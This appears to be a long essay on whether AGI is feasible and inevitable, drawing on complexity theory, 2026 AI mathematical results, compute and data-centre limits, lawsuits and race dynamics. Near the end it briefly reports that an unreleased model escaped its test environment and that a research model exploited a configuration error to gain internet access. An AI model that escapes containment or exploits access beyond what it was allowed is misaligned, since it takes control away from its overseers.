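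Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. Someone who rejects functionalism may deny that a machine thinks. That dispute is about what intelligence is, and it could continue even if AI did every job as well as people.

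The largest companies joined in when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term once had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer triggered anything in a contract. OpenAI could therefore use it more loosely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

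Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that once leading AI systems grasp how an environment works, they generally need about as many actions as people do. This is strong evidence against the view that such systems can cope only with what they have seen before. The gap between the two scores also shows that the conclusion depends on which software one counts as part of the system. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison.

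However, one benchmark covers only a small part of what people do. If AGI means matching people across all cognitive tasks, claims that it has arrived are premature, since none of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its own everyday work in 2026 met its standard for employees. By Chen and his colleagues' definition, current methods have already produced AGI. The AI Futures Project's forecasts concern AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, so they could be wrong even if Chen's group is right.

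## What worst-case hardness says about real learning problems

The Ingenia Theorem covers situations of every length and the hardest distributions that a fast program can produce. An engineering project has particular data and inputs of limited length, and an imperfect answer is often good enough. Each of these differences can turn an NP-hard problem into one that people solve routinely, so NP-hardness alone is not enough to predict whether a project will succeed.

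### Hard problems that computers solve every day

SAT, the dinner-party puzzle, is NP-hard, and with 100 guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible guest lists, or about 10³⁰. Yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking computer chip designs, often on problems with far more than 100 variables.

Many of these solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose the host's conditions include these:

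- If Ann comes, Ben must come.
- If Ann comes, Carla must come.
- Ben and Carla can't both come.

The solver guesses that Ann comes, works out that Ben and Carla must come too, and finds that this breaks the last condition. It then takes back the guess and adds a new condition, that Ann can't come. This rules out the half of the 10³⁰ guest lists that include Ann. In real puzzles, a new condition usually involves several variables and rules out a smaller share, but a solver can learn a huge number of such conditions.

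The method can still take exponential time on some problems, such as proving that 41 guests can't each have their own chair if there are only 40 chairs. A child can see this by counting, but there is no short proof of it using the solver's kind of reasoning. Chip design seldom produces problems like this, so the solvers' worst cases do little harm.

If P equaled NP, there would be a fast method for all NP problems. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need this. The exception he names is breaking codes.

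Code-breaking is an exception because cryptographers try to make the typical case hard, not just the worst case. How hard typical inputs are therefore depends on where they come from. Chip designs contain a lot of regularity that a solver can exploit, while good ciphers contain as little as possible. To predict whether learning from people will succeed, we need to know whether human behaviour is more like a chip design or a cipher, and a worst-case theorem cannot show which.

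### Problems of one size

Tractability describes how running time grows as the input size *n* increases without limit, so it doesn't determine the running time for any single size. A method that takes 1.001ⁿ steps is exponential, but for *n* = 10,000 it needs only about 22,000 steps, while a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a trillion. The exponential method is faster until *n* reaches about 31,000.

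People can take in only so much in a lifetime, so the situations they face have a maximum length. A defender of the theorem can reply that this maximum is so high that exponential growth usually becomes unmanageable long before reaching it. A program that solves SAT by trying every guest list, for example, already can't handle 100 guests. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that even the best method for a particular problem would become unmanageable before the maximum, and the theorem doesn't prove that.

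### Good-enough answers

Accepting an imperfect answer can also make an NP-hard problem easy. Suppose a museum wants to post guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end. Finding the smallest number of guards is NP-hard. A simple method is to find a corridor with no guard, post guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor has one. No two corridors chosen this way share a junction, so any solution needs a separate guard for each. The method posts two guards for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum.

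For some problems, even good-enough answers are hard to find. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture implies that, if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee using clearly fewer than twice the minimum number of guards. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the result among those that a computer has checked.

The Ingenia Theorem already allows for very poor imitations, so accepting a rougher imitation does not avoid its conclusion. That leaves the objections about typical cases and limited size.

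### How much data and how much computing

Van Rooij and colleagues write that attempts to reach human-level complexity will consume an astronomical amount of resources, "such as time and number of samples". A standard calculation gives very different answers for these two resources.

Suppose the right program is 1,000 binary digits long, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong in more than 1% of situations. The chance that a particular bad candidate gets *m* random examples all right is at most 0.99ᵐ, which is less than *e*^(−*m*/100). There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is less than

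2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *e*^(−*m*/100).

For this to be 1% or less, *m* must be at least 100 × (1,000 × ln 2 + ln 100), or about 70,000. With that many examples, a learner can be 99% confident that *any* program that fits them all is right at least 99% of the time.

The learner still has to find such a program. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates at a billion billion a second would take about 10²⁸³ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Each extra binary digit in the program requires only about 69 more examples, but it doubles the number of candidates.

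| Length of program (binary digits) | Examples needed | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70,000 | 10³⁰¹ |
| 1 million | 69 million | 10^(301,030) |
| 1 trillion | 69 trillion | 10^(300 billion) |

A neural network with about 60 billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, would belong in the last row. The upper limit on the number of examples it needs is very large but not astronomical.

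The calculation assumes that each situation has one right response, as in the card problem behind the theorem. Where people could respond in several ways, a learner can predict probabilities, and a similar limit applies. In both cases the amount of data grows in proportion to the length of the program, provided that some program of that length fits. The theorem concerns computing time, so it doesn't support the claim that the number of samples must be astronomical. In the theorem's hard cases, a modest number of samples contains enough information, but no fast method can extract it.

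A learner that only memorised would need astronomical amounts of data, because it would have to see nearly every situation. Guerzhoy suggests that the claim may rest on a comparison with such learners. He reads van Rooij's group as implying that language models, like *n*-gram models, need exponentially many examples.

One could defend a weaker form of the claim, because a fast method may need much more data than a slow one. The fast method might find an approximate pattern quickly but need many extra examples to correct it. How much more data it needs depends on the method and on the patterns in the data, so defending the weaker claim would again require knowing something about human behaviour. Companies train a network by gradual adjustment rather than by testing candidates one by one. This isn't guaranteed to succeed, but it takes a feasible amount of time.

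### The assumption that NP does not lie within BPP

The theorem also depends on the unproved assumption that NP does not lie within BPP, the class of problems that fast algorithms that make random choices can solve. Such an algorithm has to be right only two-thirds of the time on every input, because one can run it 101 times and take the majority answer, which has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

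The assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because every problem in P is also in BPP. Most specialists expect that random choices add little power, which would make the two assumptions nearly equivalent. One of OpenAI's October 2026 results supports this expectation by showing that random choices add no power to computers with very little memory.

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), in a passage written two years earlier, gives two main reasons for believing that P and NP differ. The first is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for SAT. The second, which it calls more compelling, is that such a method would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Other conjectures about hardness have less support. For example, many theorists believed that no method could find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers in much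 less than *n*² steps, but only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to that one.

In autumn 2026, AI found fast methods that generations of specialists had missed, which weakens the argument from failed attempts but doesn't affect the other reason. Fortnow still thinks settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, although he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

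### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, NP-hard problems need not take fully exponential time. Theorists who claim exponential time rely on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition mentions three variables. Under the hypothesis, for some fixed *c* above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, where *n* is the number of variables.

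In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), in which Fortnow explains the result, gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

Because √(log *n*) eventually grows faster than log log *n*, this exponent becomes smaller than *cn* for every fixed positive *c*. The algorithm also counts the solutions instead of only determining whether any exist. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) does this too. The *o(n)* in the title is standard notation for an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. The Claude model that found the core of that algorithm produced 14 million tokens of output.

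A smaller exponent can greatly reduce the number of steps. If a method took 2^(√*n*) steps instead of 2ⁿ, an input with 400 variables would need 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, instead of 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. The new algorithms save far less than this hypothetical method. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constant factors, the formula gives an exponent of about 423 for 400 variables, which is worse than the exponent of 400 for trying every combination.

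In practice the algorithm saves no time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that even the better version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning on practical puzzles. The theoretical status of 3-SAT changed greatly without changing the time needed to solve any actual puzzle. If a proof that a problem is easier than expected can be irrelevant at every realistic size, so can a proof that a problem is hard.

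The refutation also has limits in theory. It gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through *n* cities, which still takes about 2ⁿ steps with the best methods. Translating that problem into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the saving disappears. Theorists had also used the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, such as finding a group of *k* people in a large crowd who all know one another. Those conclusions have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

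The Ingenia Theorem does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it still stands. But the refutation makes it harder to conclude that an NP-hard problem takes an astronomical number of steps. A weaker conjecture could replace the hypothesis in that argument, namely that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for some *c* above zero. If that is true, a polynomial-time reduction gives AI-by-Learning a bound of the same form, perhaps with a smaller *c*. Nobody knows what *c* would be. If it were 0.1, the bound would reach 2¹⁰⁰ steps only when a situation took 10²⁰ bits to describe. That is roughly 100,000 times the visual data that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has taken in.

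In 2016 Fortnow listed the strong form of the hypothesis and the unique games conjecture among assumptions that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove in the near future. *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) added that nobody could be completely confident in them. Ten years later, AI had refuted one and proved the other. Specialists' belief in a hardness assumption is evidence for it, but an argument that depends on the assumption can't be stronger than the assumption itself.

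### The argument from evolution

Guerzhoy argues that if producing human minds is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. He acknowledges that a selection effect could explain such an event. If minds arose on only one planet in 10³⁰, everyone who wondered about it would still live on such a planet, so our existence doesn't show that minds arise easily. But he points out that doubting that P and NP differ is only somewhat uncommon among specialists, and he thinks that assuming they differ in an argument about language models may beg the question.

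The case evolution faced may also have been easier than the general problem, because a search that rewards partial success can be quick even when blind guessing would take far too long. 10⁴⁰ random trials would be enough to hit a particular string of about 130 binary digits, while the human genome contains about six billion. Many different genomes would have produced intelligent creatures, but the gap is so large that small changes must have brought advantages along the way, each of which natural selection could preserve.

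*How intractability spans the cognitive and evolutionary levels of explanation* (2020), by Patricia Rich, Mark Blokpoel, Ronald de Haan and Iris van Rooij, argues that appealing to evolution may only move the difficulty. A psychologist might explain quick decisions by supposing that people have inherited shortcuts suited to their surroundings. But finding suitable shortcuts can itself be intractable, so the psychologist also has to explain how evolution found them. Three of these researchers later worked on the Ingenia Theorem, and the paper on the theorem cites the 2020 work as an example of how formal analysis can test claims about what could evolve.

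This is a good answer to anyone who assumes evolution can solve a problem however hard it is, but it does less to defend the theorem's broader conclusion. If adaptation is intractable in general and evolution produced people anyway, either evolution was extraordinarily lucky or its case was easier than the general one. Engineers might also face an easier case, though evolution's success doesn't prove that they do.

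### A test from mathematics

An older argument of the same kind has now had a test. Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, argue from complexity theory that AI will not radically change how hard it is to settle important open questions in mathematics. Their basic argument runs as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics. Its difficulty is approximately that of the general problem of deciding whether a statement follows from given axioms.
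2. For a wide range of mathematical theories, that general problem has very high complexity.
3. Problems of very high complexity are inherently difficult for any computer that people can build.
4. Settling important open questions will therefore remain inherently difficult, whatever advances AI makes.

The second premise rests on theorems, some of which are much stronger than NP-hardness. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from a set of axioms. A program can do this for arithmetic with addition alone, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in the 1970s that the time required grows faster than exponentially.

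The difficulty of the general problem doesn't determine how hard any particular theorem is to prove, so Dean and Naibo added evidence about what computers had achieved. They wrote that automated methods had not settled any question that mathematicians would call important, and had succeeded mostly by variants of brute force. One of their examples is a 2016 result about colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² share a colour. A SAT solver showed that this becomes impossible once the numbers reach 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour that many numbers, so the result also shows how well a solver can sometimes do on an NP-hard kind of problem.

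Dean and Naibo also noticed that computers had settled statements of a particular logical form, which claim that some number has a property a program can easily check. If such a statement is true, a program can confirm it by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds an example. Most famous problems are about *every* number, and no search through examples can confirm those. Dean and Naibo knew of no important question of this form that a computer had settled, judging importance by lists such as the Millennium Prize Problems. They accepted that enough successes could make their basic argument obsolete.

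By that standard, the successes have come. Fortnow describes a computer-generated, formally checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. People working with AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which can be restated as a claim about every whole number. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems.

Brute force can't explain these results. Even if each of the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's algorithm had been a separate guess, there would have been only enough guesses to try every string of 23 binary digits, or about three letters of text. Dean and Naibo had left open that a machine might find an important proof by something like brute force, because a program can check a proof, but they did not foresee that a machine might find one without brute force.

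The theorems in their argument still hold, but the first premise failed. It used the difficulty of the general problem to estimate the difficulty of the questions people ask. Mathematicians tend to ask questions that connect with what they already know, rather than picking at random from all possible statements, and those connections help both people and machines find proofs. Part of the conclusion may survive, since OpenAI's models solved fewer than 10% of the problems they received, and Computational Complexity notes that none of the results brings P versus NP closer to being resolved.

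Van Rooij and colleagues make a similar inference from all distributions to the human one. The mathematical case shows that such an inference can fail even when the general problem is far harder than NP-hard. It doesn't show that the inference fails for human behaviour, where no program can check an answer as reliably as it can check a proof.

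## Whether feasible means inevitable

Even if machines can feasibly learn human behaviour, it doesn't follow that anyone will build AGI. NASA landed people on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, so the journey was feasible, yet nobody landed there in the following fifty years. AGI is inevitable only if some method will work, people will have the resources to use it, and nobody will permanently stop them.

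### The demand for a procedure

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable procedure that provably finds it, and that the Ingenia Theorem rules out any such procedure. The second claim fails if the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour. The first doesn't depend on the theorem, but on its own it supports only the conclusion that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

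Their demand goes too far in one respect, because an outcome can be inevitable without anyone being able to prove it. Someone who keeps rolling a die is practically bound to get a six, although they have no procedure for producing one. The demand is better understood as a condition for *knowing* that AGI is inevitable. Even then, the method needs to finish in time at realistic problem sizes, which is not quite the same as being tractable.

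A known procedure for building human-level AI would not by itself make it inevitable, because someone would also have to use the procedure. NASA had a procedure for landing people on the Moon that had worked six times, but it stopped the landings in 1972.

A procedure that provably finds AGI would also have to recognise it. *The Relativity of AGI* offers a proof that no program can correctly decide whether each possible system is AGI. This is another result about all possible systems, so it doesn't prevent people from recognising a particular one by testing it. The paper's simpler point is more useful here. A claim that AGI is inevitable has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, the scoring and the resources.

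### Confidence without a guarantee

Engineers seldom have a proof that a project will succeed. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in 1961, nobody could have proved that it would work. But Newton's laws determined how fast the rocket had to go, and NASA could test most stages of the journey separately. By July 1969 its engineers were confident enough to launch. Their confidence was justified, but President Nixon's staff were also right to prepare a speech in case the astronauts couldn't leave the Moon.

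It would be unfair to hold AI companies to a standard of proof that the Moon landing didn't meet. They have evidence too, including scaling laws and the mathematical results of 2026. But they lack an equivalent of Newton's laws, a theory they could use to calculate how much computation AGI requires.

Without such a theory, even experts can be badly wrong about a technology that physics allows. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The Sun already showed that fusion works, but fifty years later there was still no fusion power station. Human brains likewise show that general intelligence is physically possible, but engineers can infer little from that about how long it will take to build.

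Suppose someone is 95% sure that current methods can produce AGI, 95% sure that the resources will be available if they can, and 95% sure that nobody will stop the work if both are true. The chance of AGI by this route is then about 86%. It would be reasonable to plan for AGI, but there is still about a one in seven chance that current methods never produce it. Refuting the Ingenia Theorem might justify raising the first figure, but not the other two.

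The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who claims that AGI is certain to arrive. Even Guerzhoy, who rejects the theorem's application to people, doesn't claim this. Anyone who says that AGI will never arrive has the same burden, because a gap in the argument for inevitability is not evidence of impossibility.

### Delay and prevention

One could argue that anything feasible will eventually happen. If there were a 10% chance each decade that someone built AGI, the chance would reach 65% after a century and 96% after three centuries, and it would continue to rise toward 100%.

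This assumes that the chance per decade never falls. If it started at 10% and halved every decade, the total chance would never exceed 19%. An obstacle can therefore prevent AGI, rather than just delay it, only if it lasts and keeps the chance very low.

### Chips, power, data and money

When the proof appeared in 2024, Olivia Guest, one of the researchers behind it, said that natural resources would run out long before there was enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning. That would prevent AGI by this route, but her claim depends on the theorem. Without the theorem, the shortages of 2026 seem more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it.

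In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, at $200 a month, because it did not have enough computing capacity to meet demand, according to Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Safety work also uses computing capacity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computation being monitored, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (刘 [Liu], 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

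Data centres need electricity and land, so they need the consent of the people nearby. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In an exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns.

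Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. In Texas, the outgoing governor had already told the state's regulator to halt permits in September. His successor campaigned on a moratorium that would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. One site under construction there, meant mostly for Anthropic, would draw 6,400 megawatts, about as much as five million American homes.

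Growth can quickly make up for a 45% loss of capacity. If capacity would otherwise double every year, a country that always had 45% less would be about ten months behind. Companies could also build in other states or abroad.

A permanent freeze on total capacity would matter far more. A training run that needed a thousand times the computation available in a year would then take a thousand years, unless researchers found more efficient methods. Patel and Han's experiments suggest they might. Between 2019 and 2025, better data and better models together had the same effect as about a 44-fold increase in computation, if the two gains multiply. At that rate, the computation needed would fall a thousandfold in about 11 years. Nobody knows whether the rate would hold, especially since researchers need computation to discover better methods.

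Van Rooij and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field was running out of good training data, which they thought fitted their conclusion. Companies have since relied more on reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score a system's attempts rather than more human text. The shortage could last for work that nobody can score reliably, so data may affect whether *current methods* reach AGI at all.

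A general collapse in funding would probably only delay AGI. Funding for AI research fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. If investors lost patience with one company, another might buy its chips and hire its staff. According to the investors' figures that Liu cites, OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, or about $1.80 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter was more than $11.5 billion.

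### Governments and courts

The US government has shown that it can take a leading model off the market, which counts against the idea that governments are powerless. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. But the order concerned access to finished models, and such a short interruption is very unlikely to have changed when AGI might arrive.

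On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit organisations filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the danger. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes their argument that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The plaintiffs list the development of AGI among five practices they consider unlawful, and no court had ruled on their claims when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) described them on 13 November.

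In other cases, states are seeking less. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a motion still pending in mid-November. Eight more states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the systems share human values, Claims Journal reports. OpenAI could continue if it met these conditions, so the states' demands would mainly affect timing. The nonprofits want a halt, but even a complete victory would bind only the companies they sued, and developers in China could continue.

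National policy could reach further. President Trump has favoured rapid development to stay ahead of China and has largely left AI companies to regulate themselves, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The Democrats who won control of Congress in November want more regulation. But a national law could prevent AGI only if other countries adopted similar rules or couldn't build it themselves.

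### The argument from competition

Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI have argued that one developer's restraint is futile because another will carry on. Simple arithmetic supports this argument if developers decide independently. Suppose ten groups could build AGI, and each had a 95% chance of holding back throughout a given decade. The chance that all ten held back would be about 60% over one decade and about 8% over five.

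In reality the decisions are linked, because a treaty or limits on chip supply can restrain many groups at once, and each group's choice depends on what it expects from the others. Suppose a company values a joint pause with its rival at 3, a race between them at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If it values racing ahead while its rival pauses at 4, it will continue whatever the rival does. If it values racing ahead at only 2, perhaps because it fears losing control of its own system, it will pause as long as it trusts the rival to do the same. In the second case competition is an obstacle to agreement, but it doesn't make restraint futile.

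Some evidence supports the second case. Swenson reports that several chief executives have supported slowing down so that safety measures can catch up, but Siddiqui warns that rival laboratories may find it hard to agree on a pause.

OpenAI has also paused without waiting for an agreement. It stopped some frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Liu reports that reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks, while the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. It had resumed by 24 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A leading company can evidently stop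 for weeks while its rivals continue, but nobody has yet shown that one would stop for years.

There are historical precedents for both sides. With the hydrogen bomb, competition overrode restraint. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the United States against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Most of its members hoped that American restraint would set an example. According to a later account by R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, President Truman asked whether the Soviets could build such a bomb, was told they could, and concluded that he had no choice. The United States tested its first full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955. Soviet physicists had begun working on the idea before Truman's decision, so American restraint alone would probably not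 have stopped them.

Restraint has held with human cloning. Researchers in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, a group in Oregon made cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells in 2013, and researchers in China announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018. Cloning a person is therefore probably feasible, but no birth has been confirmed. Dozens of countries ban it, though no binding worldwide treaty does.

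AGI is more like the hydrogen bomb than human cloning, because companies and governments expect a large advantage from having it first, whereas hardly anyone stands to gain much from cloning a person. But cloning is enough to refute the general claim that people always build what they can. AGI also differs from the bomb in a way that favours restraint, because some of the people building AI fear that their systems would act on their own, which Truman had no reason to fear of an American bomb.

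Restraint would prevent AGI rather than delay it only if it covered every group able to build AGI and lasted for as long as they had that ability. Few groups have it at present because the cost is enormous, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. If training methods keep becoming more efficient, more groups will be able to afford the attempt, and enforcement will get harder.
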